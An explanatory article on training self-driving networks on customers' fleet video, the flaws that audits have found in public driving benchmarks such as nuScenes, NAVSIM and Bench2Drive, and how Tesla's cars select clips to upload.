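# Training self-driving networks on fleet video: the data flywheel and what it means for proving safety

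## From fixed datasets to video from customers' cars

A self-driving network is a neural network that turns readings from a car's sensors, chiefly camera images, into a planned path or commands for the steering, brakes and accelerator. Developers train it on recordings of driving, mostly by people. Academic researchers have usually taken these recordings from a curated benchmark, which is a fixed and usually public dataset with a set test split (a portion held back for scoring) and a scoring rule for comparing methods. Several companies now train on fleet video, which consists of camera recordings from vehicles in everyday use, along with speed, steering and braking data. They deploy the trained network to the same vehicles, collect what those vehicles record, retrain and deploy again. The industry calls this cycle the data flywheel.

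Tesla runs the largest and best-documented program for training self-driving networks on video from customers' cars. Training this way gives a developer far more driving data than any benchmark contains. It also makes safety harder to prove, because outsiders cannot examine the data and the network changes with every release.

### Modular software and end-to-end networks

For two decades most developers built driving software as a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Localisation first places the car on a detailed map, and perception then detects vehicles, people and drivable road. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path among them, and control converts the path into steering and pedal commands. Engineers define what passes from one module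 to the next, often a list of boxes around nearby objects, so they can test or replace one module without changing the others.

The design also loses information at those interfaces. A box around a half-hidden pedestrian includes no measure of the detection's uncertainty unless an engineer added one, and later modules build on the mistakes of earlier ones. Driving also has a long tail of situations that are each very rare but together matter for safety, and nobody can write a rule for every one.

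An end-to-end network is a single network trained to turn sensor input directly into a planned path or control commands. Training compares its output with the desired driving and adjusts every layer, back to the camera input, so engineers don't have to decide what the intermediate layers represent. The trained network is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the car senses to what it does. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, defends this design in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) with the example of a puddle on a two-way road. He points out that a rule against entering the oncoming lane would conflict there with a rule for avoiding puddles, and that the right choice depends on whether traffic is coming and how far ahead the car can see.

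According to Elluswamy, thirty seconds of video from eight cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, the units in which a network processes its input. In this design, the network must reduce them to two values, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. With that much input, it can easily learn accidental correlations during training.

Developers also disagree about whether to rely on such a network alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz run an end-to-end network beside a conventional rule-based system and switch to the rules when the network's confidence drops. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that hybrids often combine the weaknesses of both approaches. Kendall and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in this debate.

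When a car drives badly, engineers can often repair the faulty module if the software is modular, but with an end-to-end network they mostly have to change the examples it learns from. In the Nvidia study *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a shift from software integration to data engineering. This shift largely explains why companies now compete over driving video.

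### Supervision and testing

In supervised driving, a human remains responsible for watching the road and must be ready to take control from the system at any moment (a takeover). Tesla sells a system of this kind as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The driver enters a destination, and the car steers, brakes and chooses lanes all the way there. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet was driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD by late April 2026, twice the rate at the start of the year.

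Unsupervised driving has no such human. Waymo began an unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025. Tesla followed in June with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and Elluswamy said in early 2026 that the company had removed the monitors. Because the network and the driver both contribute to supervised driving, a safe supervised mile does not show that the network would have driven it safely alone.

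An open-loop test scores a network's predicted driving against a recording, which the prediction cannot change. If the predicted path drifts left, the next frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, on a road or in simulation, so the drift shows up in the next image and small errors can accumulate. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, warned that a network trained on plenty of human driving may score very well in open-loop tests and still drive poorly.

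### Two ways of developing

One of the best-known benchmarks, *nuScenes*, was made the older way. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded it in Boston and Singapore with two Renault Zoe electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). From a larger set of recordings, they picked 84 logs by hand, totalling 15 hours and 242 kilometres. They then chose 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds that they considered interesting, with busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers, ambulances or animals. Expert annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes in two frames for every second of video.

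For object detection, a detection counts as a match if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre. The final score averages over four such distances, from half a metre to four metres, and over ten classes. The scenes are split into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing (*ReDrive*, 2026). Anyone may use the data for non-commercial research, so methods from 2019 and 2026 can be tested on the same scenes.

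In a data flywheel, selection begins in the car, where a trigger (a rule or small network) selects stretches of driving to save and upload. The company's test collection also changes. Elluswamy described a database of past failures that Tesla replays on newer networks.

| | Curated benchmark | Data flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | The dataset's makers, before release | The company, continually, by means of triggers |
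| Test set | Fixed, and the same for every method | Internal, and growing as cars meet new failures |
| Who can inspect it | Researchers who accept the licence | The company; outsiders have only what it publishes |
| What counts as progress | A higher score than earlier methods on the same scenes | Fewer failures and takeovers than the previous release |
| How often the system changes | The dataset can stay the same for years while methods come and go | With each software release, on cars already in use |

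When FSD version 15 reached early-access customers in November 2026, Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. Nedelea observed in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not give the starting figure or the driving conditions, and without them nobody outside Tesla can check the claim.

### How much driving each side has

Public datasets have grown a great deal since KITTI, which has six hours of raw footage from Karlsruhe. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) places KITTI at the start of the first generation of datasets, in 2012. The planning benchmark nuPlan has about 1,200 hours by most counts, though Naumann and colleagues count 1,282. Its makers released only 120 of those hours with the full sensor data, including camera footage. But hours are a crude measure. Waymo's public dataset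 for end-to-end driving, introduced in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has only about 12 hours, but its makers filled it with situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time.

Larger collections exist. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) indexes more than 36,000 hours of ordinary city driving from YouTube dashcam videos, which lack the surround-camera views and synchronised vehicle data of a purpose-built set. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses multi-camera footage from 28 countries. The supplier, NATIX, has so far made 100 hours of it public.

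| Collection | Hours of driving | Origin | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15 in the selected logs, 5.5 in the labelled scenes | Two test cars | Public, non-commercial |
| nuPlan | About 1,200 to 1,300 | Four cities in the US and Singapore | Public |
| Nvidia PhysicalAI-AV | 1,727 | 25 countries | Public under Nvidia's licence |
| Nvidia's internal study set | 8,192 | More than 10 countries | Nvidia |
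| CROWD | 36,204 | YouTube dashcam videos | Public index of videos |
| Tesla's training set of 2021 | About 2,800 | Customers' cars | Tesla |
| Tesla's fleet in 2026 | About 4.4 million a day, mostly never collected | Customers' cars | Tesla |

The last row converts Elluswamy's statement that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day. Elluswamy offered this as a rough order of magnitude, and it is plausible, since 4.4 million cars each driving an hour a day would produce that much. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 500 years of driving is about 130 million miles. That is several times the daily FSD mileage that Electrek reported, so much of this driving must be done by hand.

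Nearly all the video from customers' cars shows motorway driving and other routine situations, and Tesla doesn't upload it. The 2021 training set contained about a million ten-second clips, or some 2,800 hours, only a little over twice the size of nuPlan. Tesla's advantage at that time therefore came more from how much video it could choose from than from how much it trained on. Elluswamy did not give the size of the training set then in use in his 2025 talk.

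### From Nvidia's 2016 network to FSD version 12

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, an early end-to-end driving system, steered a car with a small neural network in 1989. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at Nvidia returned to the approach in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), with far more computing power and about 72 hours of recorded driving. Their network had about 250,000 parameters, or adjustable values, and turned the image from a single front camera into a steering command. Training reduced the squared difference between this command and the human driver's. Recordings of competent driving include few recoveries from mistakes, so the team added shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

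On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That still allows one human intervention every five minutes if each counts as six seconds, as it did in the team's simulator. The experiment showed that a network could learn to follow lanes and roads from less than a hundred hours of video, without being explicitly trained to recognize lane markings.

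Tesla arrived at the same design through its work on perception. In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described the company's method as a "data engine". According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019), engineers build a dataset, train a network, deploy it, add the errors they notice to the dataset and repeat the process. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* gives an example in which Tesla trained a detector for partly hidden stop signs on the images it already had, sent the detector to the fleet with instructions to return similar images, and received tens of thousands of new examples.

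By mid-2021, Tesla had a dataset of 1.5 petabytes and a fleet of more than a million cars, according to Shapiro in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*. The dataset contained six billion labelled objects and had been through the data engine's loop seven times, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

In these years the data engine mainly improved what the software could recognise. FSD version 12, released in 2024, extended learning to the driving itself. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as a single network that turns camera input into vehicle control, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code. This changed what the fleet's data had to supply. A person can say whether a clip contains a stop sign, but there is no single correct answer for how early to brake for one, and Tesla used human driving as its guide. According to Nedelea, Tesla now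 uses internet video as well as fleet video, and trained the image-processing part of version 15 on millions of internet videos.

### One full turn of the flywheel

The cycle can start with a fault, such as one Tesla has described publicly, in which its cars braked for vehicles parked at the side of the road. To find more cases of such a fault, engineers set triggers, and the cars upload clips that match. Software then produces the training labels, a step called auto-labelling, usually offline with larger models and knowledge of later frames. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that Tesla added 14,000 videos of the parked-car fault to its training set and retrained the network, which could then detect that a car had no driver and that there was no need to brake. Before release, engineers can replay old failures in a learned simulator, a network that generates the next camera images from past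 images and the car's actions. They can also use shadow mode, running the new network in cars without letting it steer and comparing its output with what the driver did. The company then sends the update to customers over the air. The updated cars drive somewhat differently, and their recordings feed the next cycle.

### Who runs such loops, and with which cars

At the end of 2026, Tesla is no longer the only company using customers' cars this way. The carmaker Rivian describes its own data flywheel, in which a recorder in each car selects important events for upload and the company sends an updated network back to the fleet. Rivian's newest design adds radar and a lidar to the cameras, whereas Tesla's driving network relies on cameras. Wayve, which has no consumer fleet of its own, supplies software to carmakers such as Nissan. It pools recordings from dashcams, commercial fleets, manufacturers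 and robot operators, so its network must handle many sensor arrangements. Nvidia, which supplies Mercedes-Benz, combines recorded driving with large-scale simulation.

The kind of fleet affects what a company can learn from it. Owners of consumer cars drive in many different places, so their video covers a wide area and regularly captures rare events. They also drive by hand much of the time and correct the system when it errs, so the recordings contain both demonstrations of human driving and takeovers. But the company does not control where they drive or how attentive they are.

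A robotaxi operator such as Waymo decides where its vehicles go and can fit them with more expensive sensors. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as a comparable Tesla's, which limits how fast the fleet can grow. Robotaxis also stay within a defined service area. When they carry passengers unsupervised, they have no driver whose actions the next network could copy.

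Test fleets, like the two Renaults that recorded nuScenes, go exactly where engineers send them and carry the most complete instruments, but they are small. To gather more data, researchers have occasionally fitted volunteers' own cars with recording equipment. One European project, UDRIVE, gathered more than 88,000 hours of vehicle data in 19 months, far more than nuPlan holds. Alam and colleagues note that such studies are expensive and that privacy and access restrictions often keep other researchers from using the recordings.

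## What curated driving benchmarks measure and where they mislead

Companies mostly keep their fleet recordings private, so researchers compare driving networks on a few public benchmarks. The main ones for end-to-end networks are nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Researchers who audited them found that a network can get much of the score without responding to the traffic in front of it.

### Distance from the human driver on nuScenes

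The makers of nuScenes designed it for detecting objects, and other researchers later adopted it for planning. A planning network receives the sensor data for one moment and predicts the car's position at six points over the next three seconds. The displacement error at each point is the straight-line distance between the predicted position (x̂, ŷ) and the position (x, y) that the human driver reached:

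error = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

To compute the collision rate, the scoring code places a car-sized box at each predicted point and checks whether it overlaps an annotated vehicle or pedestrian. Collision rate and displacement error are both open-loop measures. Displacement error also counts any departure from the human driver's path as a mistake, so a network that waits behind a parked van scores worse if the driver went round it, even where waiting is safe.

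nuScenes has no official planning score, and research teams wrote their own code. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes two incompatible conventions. Under one, the "error at two seconds" is the error at that instant. Under the other, it is the average of the errors at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, which is nearly always smaller. UniAD, a widely cited camera-based network, has an average error of 1.03 metres by the first convention and 0.69 metres by the second.

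Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed how little these numbers required of a network. Their AD-MLP had no camera or lidar input. It received 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, about 20% below the 0.37 metres of VAD, the best camera-based network in the comparison. (The same comparison lists UniAD at 1.03 metres, a figure from the other convention, so AD-MLP's lead over UniAD looks larger than it was.)

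VAD did have the lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check also divided the ground into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that the check counted about 2% of the human drivers' trajectories as collisions, although no car had hit anything.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network without cameras did so well. Ego status is the car's own motion, such as its speed, acceleration and heading. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where its current motion predicts its path over the next three seconds well. The team removed past positions from AD-MLP's input because a human driver had produced them, and the network still matched UniAD and VAD.

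They then replaced all the camera pictures with blank images. VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres, so VAD was planning mainly from the speed reading. The blank images did some harm that the average error hides, raising the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

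Li and colleagues also added a measure that nuScenes planning had lacked, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. By this measure the camera-less network did worse than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%. An optional last step in UniAD, which shifts the planned path away from other vehicles, raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The collision rate alone would have made this step look like an improvement, because that rate fell from 0.62% to 0.51%.

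### NAVSIM's composite score

In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) tried to close these loopholes while still using real recordings. They started from the part of nuPlan that has full sensor data, where a car that holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human driver. To remove the easy scenes, they dropped every scene in which this baseline scored above 80. They also dropped every scene in which the human scored below 80, which usually meant the annotations were faulty. On the remaining scenes, the baseline scores 22 and the human scores 95. The filtered data has about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing.

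The network sees the sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The simulation yields five subscores between 0 and 1, which combine into the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for "drivable area compliance", or staying on the road. Both are penalties that multiply the rest of the score, so hitting another road user or leaving the road sets the scene's score to zero, and hitting a static object halves it. The terms in brackets form a weighted average. EP is progress along the route, TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time to collision, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

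A plan that avoids collisions, stays on the road, makes 80% of the possible progress, keeps its distance and rides smoothly scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92 out of 100. If it comes too close to the car ahead without touching it, the score drops to 50. If it crosses the edge of the road, the score is zero. The benchmark averages these scores across scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to subscores that have already been averaged. For the constant-speed baseline, doing so gives 17.9 instead of the correct 20.6.

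The human driver scores 94.8 on the test set and loses nearly all of the other five points on progress. NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner that is given the exact position of everything in the scene and drives more briskly than people do. *DriveZero* (2026) presents the first end-to-end network to beat the human score, which it did by scoring 92.5 on progress to the human's 87.5. Its collision and road-keeping subscores were above 99, while the human's were 100. The human's 100 is partly a result of the filter, which would have removed any scene where the human collided. Beating the human on NAVSIM therefore means covering more ground in four seconds at about the same level of safety.

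Dauner and colleagues checked their score, PDMS, against closed-loop simulation with 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned. PDMS agreed with the closed-loop results better than displacement errors did for every type of planner. They also noted that PDMS does not account for traffic lights or stop signs, and that a network never has to recover from its own mistakes because it plans only once.

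A second version, NAVSIMv2, addresses part of this. Its scoring formula, as given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), adds multiplied penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and weighted terms for lane keeping and another comfort check. It also tests each network a second time, from artificial camera views rendered slightly off the recorded path.

### Closed-loop driving in Bench2Drive

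Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, in which other traffic reacts to the car. *iPad* (2025) describes 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical situation. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation and test merging, overtaking, emergency braking, yielding and obeying traffic signs. Routes on CARLA's main leaderboard are much longer, at 7 to 10 kilometres, according to *AdaWM* (2025).

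*DriveDPO* (2025) describes the two main metrics. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit for the distance completed, with penalties for violations. AD-MLP, which had the lowest error on nuScenes, has a driving score of 18.1 here and a success rate of zero.

Closed-loop scoring also has faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the software that turns a network's planned path into steering commands. Bench2Drive's default controller can override the network's steering and aim at the next point on the route, and in some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When the team switched this behaviour off and tested two networks on the same ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed (52.4 to 52.5).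 Under the default settings, a car that used no camera input, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6.

Ten routes are a small sample, and the full benchmark may separate networks better. But many papers report results on this subset, where a score of about 50 is close to what route-following alone achieves. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a stranger fault in the comfort score, which correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.97 across eight networks) with the time a car spent standing still. The code calculates comfort second by second, so each second that a car is stuck counts as comfortable.

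### Driving from memories of earlier trips

A simple network given only ego status, such as the car's speed and acceleration, scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, far below the best camera-based networks. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked how much a network gains from knowing the road but not the traffic on it.

Löwens and colleagues modified DrivoR, a leading camera-based network that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026). DrivoR compresses its camera images into 64 tokens, proposes 64 possible paths and picks the one it rates highest. Löwens and colleagues ran the image-processing part over the whole training set and stored each scene's tokens with the car's position and heading. At test time their version, MemoryDrivoR, receives no images of the scene. Instead, it plans from the stored tokens of up to ten scenes, each from a different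 drive that passed within 20 metres. Most of these drives took place several weeks before or after the test scene, so their tokens contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place tends to be, but nothing about the cars and pedestrians there during the test. The network still receives the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command.

MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. One memory per scene was enough for 89.8. The team ran the same comparison on other benchmarks:

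| Test | Cameras | Memories of earlier drives | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

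RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that reconstruct real scenes photorealistically. RealEngine's results come from only 14 ordinary scenes and 21 with added road users, but they isolate the cause well because the scenes come from NAVSIM. The network with memories matched the one with cameras when it planned once, but scored 16 points lower when it had to keep planning and 26 points lower when the testers added road users who weren't in the original scenes. In that last test, it also did worse than the network with neither.

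Löwens and colleagues attribute the NAVSIM result to the short test and the information in the starting speed. If the human driver had begun to brake for a red light, the network receives the recorded deceleration as input. Its memory also contains the crossing ahead, so it continues braking. It also drives cautiously where traffic is usually dense, and a slow car meets few other road users in four seconds. The subscores fit this account because the collision subscore fell only from 99.0 to 98.3, while progress fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

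Every Bench2Drive route begins with the car standing still, so a model can't infer anything from the starting speed, and a route takes far longer than four seconds. MemoryDrivoR finished 21 of the 220 routes without a violation. These included all five routes where a vehicle merges onto a motorway, because always slowing down before the junction was enough. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its driving score was 28.2, compared with 64.5 with cameras. But length alone does not make a test demanding. HUGSIM episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, and using memories still scored close to using cameras, probably because the scenarios derive from only 12 mostly straight routes.

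The experiment shows that the NAVSIM score of DrivoR with cameras would hardly change if the network did not detect every pedestrian, so a high score is weak evidence that a network can respond to other road users. These results do not show that camera-based networks ignore traffic, and DrivoR with cameras may well detect every pedestrian in NAVSIM.

### When test scenes lie on training roads

MemoryDrivoR could find memories for the test scenes because NAVSIM's training cars had driven the same streets. Ordinary camera-based networks may also memorise those streets during training and recognise them in the test. Researchers who build maps from camera images had already encountered this problem. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples in nuScenes lie within five metres of a training sample. When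 they separated the sets geographically, mapping networks lost more than half their accuracy.

Löwens and colleagues tested whether the camera-based DrivoR owed its performance to memorised locations, and concluded that this was unlikely to be the main explanation. They retrained it without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there, on NAVSIMv2. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test with two towns held out of Bench2Drive, the driving score stayed at about 61.

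Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, reached a different answer three months later. They found that 89.6% of NAVSIMv1's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, and made a new split that cuts this share to 0.2%. They then trained each network twice, once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither was trained on. Only the original split's training data could include other scenes from the same places.

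| Network | Trained on original split | Trained on separated split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego status only | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The last row roughly shows how much the change of training data affects a network that cannot recognise a place. The rest of the loss seems to come from memorised places. DiffusionDrive's advantage was 6.9 points where a training car had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Networks trained on the original split also drew roads correctly where no camera could see them. Much of the loss came from outright failures, as the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

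Poh and colleagues also repeated the Pittsburgh test on recorded scenes, with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, both networks lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. So the two teams got opposite results from nearly the same experiment. They used different networks, but that probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since DrivoR also lost 9.1 points in Pittsburgh under the new split at places where a training car had passed. The other difference is that the earlier result counted NAVSIMv2's second stage, which uses artificial views from off the recorded path, and the later one didn't. Memorising places may help a network less from those views, but Poh and colleagues leave that question open.

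Memorised streets therefore add a few points to NAVSIM scores, and more in some cities. The main finding of *Driving on Memory* still holds, because when Löwens and colleagues gave the planner a detailed map instead of memories, it scored 86.6 without any information about traffic. A geographically separated test set would show how well a network drives on new roads, but a network could still score well on it by using the road layout and ignoring pedestrians.

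### The case for public benchmarks

All these faults were found because the benchmarks are public, so outsiders could blank the cameras, redraw the split or switch off part of the controller, then publish the result for others to check. Several of the repairs are public too. NAVSIM's filter addresses the complaint about straight driving on nuScenes, and Poh and colleagues are releasing their split.

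Public tests are also easy to run and repeat. NAVSIM's filtered data fit in a 450-gigabyte download, and a network without random elements gets exactly the same score each time. This allowed Dauner and colleagues to compare networks from research groups that had never used the same test. TransFuser, which trains in one day on one graphics processor, and PARA-Drive, which needs 80 processors for three days, both scored 84.0. Three trainings of TransFuser with different random starting points varied by about half a point. That gives a rough idea of how large a lead must be to be meaningful, and networks at the top of the NAVSIMv1 ranking often differ by less.

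The 2024 paper on driving without manual annotation defends open-loop tests, arguing that the problem on nuScenes is the choice of scenes and measures. Of the 6,019 validation samples, 5,309 have the command to go straight. In the other 710, errors are larger and the differences between methods are clearer. UniAD's average error, for example, is 0.98 metres going straight and 1.48 metres turning left. Open-loop tests are also fast enough to run many times a day during development.

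This defence holds for some purposes. Rankings can hold even when absolute scores do not. The four networks that Poh and colleagues tested finished in the same order on both splits, although the gaps between them changed. A developer can thus use a well-chosen open-loop test to learn which of two designs plans turns better. But such a test can miss large differences. In the RealEngine results, two versions of DrivoR that tied in the open-loop test differed by 16 points once they had to drive. A further question is whether open-loop gains carry over as training data grow.

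### What a private fleet test set changes

A company with a large fleet can avoid some of these weaknesses. It can hold back whole towns for testing, collect thousands of examples of a rare situation, and keep adding scenes in which earlier versions failed. The recordings come from the cameras and roads its customers use. Only the company's own engineers, not its competitors, can tune their networks to the test.

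A large, secret test set still has the other problems. Replaying a fleet recording is an open-loop test, and the first frames show whether the driver had begun to brake. Customers also drive the same streets every day, so randomly splitting fleet video would put most test scenes on roads that also appear in the training data. Such a split is acceptable for estimating how the cars will drive where the fleet already goes, but it would overstate how well they will drive in a new city.

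The more serious drawback of a private test set is that outsiders can't scrutinize the results. Every audit described here needed access to the test data and the scoring code, and most needed the network too. With a private set, only the company can find out whether its score depends on the cameras. If the test set also keeps growing, scores from different dates can't be compared unless the company runs the old network on the new scenes.

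The first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, used a compromise between the two. The self-driving company Motional supplied unpublished recordings. The organisers gave competitors the sensor data but withheld the annotations, and scored all 463 entries, from 143 teams, on their own server.

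## How the fleet selects which video to send back

Tesla's fleet records far more video each day than the company could store, as Elluswamy acknowledged in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Software in each car must therefore pick out a few moments while the car is moving, and whatever it leaves out never reaches the training set. Elluswamy listed three methods: explicit triggers, small neural networks that each look for one scenario, and a constant comparison of what the driving network predicted with what then happened.

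Tesla has said little about how it runs these methods now. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy skipped the details, saying he didn't want to bore the audience. The fullest public account is *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019 and the European Patent Office granted in 2025. Patents describe how an invention could work, so this one is weak evidence of what Tesla's cars run today.

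### From the camera to the training set

The patent's main example is a driving network that has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers collect some images with and without tunnel exits, train a small classifier on them and send it to the cars over the air. The classifier is separate from the driving software, so the company can send out a new one without updating that software. According to the patent, a fleet could begin gathering images of cobblestone roads within minutes of receiving a classifier for them.

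The car's cameras feed the driving network whether or not it is steering, and the classifier gives each image a score. If the score passes a threshold and any other conditions hold, the car saves the recording, along with details such as the location, weather, speed, steering angle, software version and whether automated driving was on. It then compresses the recording and uploads it over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Tesla's clips could last from 45 seconds to a minute and included satellite positions and motion-sensor readings as well as video, according to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021).

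On the company's servers, a more accurate network or a person checks whether the clip shows a tunnel exit and discards it if it doesn't. The remaining clips receive labels and go into the next round of training.

Further conditions stop cars from sending near-duplicates. A trigger might allow at most one clip every 30 minutes, and only after the car has been driving for 20 minutes. Such rules save bandwidth but skew the sample. The 20-minute rule would exclude every short trip and the start of every long one, including many of the residential streets where owners live.

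### Hard braking and takeovers

The triggers that take the least computing power apply a threshold to a signal the car already measures. The patent mentions steering angle, changes in acceleration, braking and the moment automated driving switches off. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) classes these as rule-based triggers, along with the event data recorders that detect a crash when a reading passes a set limit. These triggers need no image processing, so a car can run many of them at once.

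Other developers use the same signals. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a study of how self-driving companies obtain safety-critical recordings, lists disengagements and bug reports among their sources. Motional searches its driving logs for brake taps, swerves and takeovers by safety drivers, as it explained in *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022).

These triggers detect a driver's reaction, so they can miss hazards that don't cause a sharp one. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road and slows down early produces no spike in the data, although a network ought to copy this kind of driving. A driver who never sees the child behind the ball produces no spike either. The triggers can also go off when there is no unusual hazard, such as when a driver looking at a phone brakes late for a red light.

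Takeovers have a similar weakness, because people take control when they are impatient or decide to stop for coffee, as well as when the system makes a mistake. Engineers can use a takeover to decide where to look, but someone still has to work out whether the network did anything wrong.

### Small networks that look for one scenario

To find a tunnel exit or a tyre on the road, a trigger has to use the images. Running a separate large network for every such scenario would overload the car's computer. The patent avoids this by reusing work that the driving network has already done. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the output of an intermediate layer is a list of numbers that describes what the image contains. The trigger classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

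score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the layer's outputs, w₁ to wₙ are the classifier's weights and b is a constant. The patent's example has 1,024 outputs, so each classifier needs about a thousand multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the driving network needs. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time, swapping them in and out.

A hundred to a thousand example images may be enough to train a classifier. In the patent's example, scores run from −1 to 1, and a car saves an image that scores above 0.5 as a probable tunnel exit. It can also save images that score below −0.5 as clear examples of something else. With these settings, it discards all the images in between, although the classifier is least certain about those and training on them would probably improve it most.

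The classifier also shares the driving network's blind spots. If the intermediate layer responds the same way to a dark patch of road and a dark object lying on it, no choice of the classifier's weights can separate the two. Engineers can use the numbers from an earlier layer, which may preserve more detail, but they have to suspect the problem first.

A person also has to think of each scenario. By mid-2021 Tesla's fleet was running 221 manually implemented triggers, according to Dynamically Typed. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports, from a talk by Karpathy, that they took four months to develop. They covered scenarios such as cars with objects on the roof and the entrances and exits of tunnels. When asked, Karpathy doubted that software could invent the triggers. He said general-purpose triggers would not match the network's actual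 errors, and that the difficulty of a tunnel entrance was "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit".

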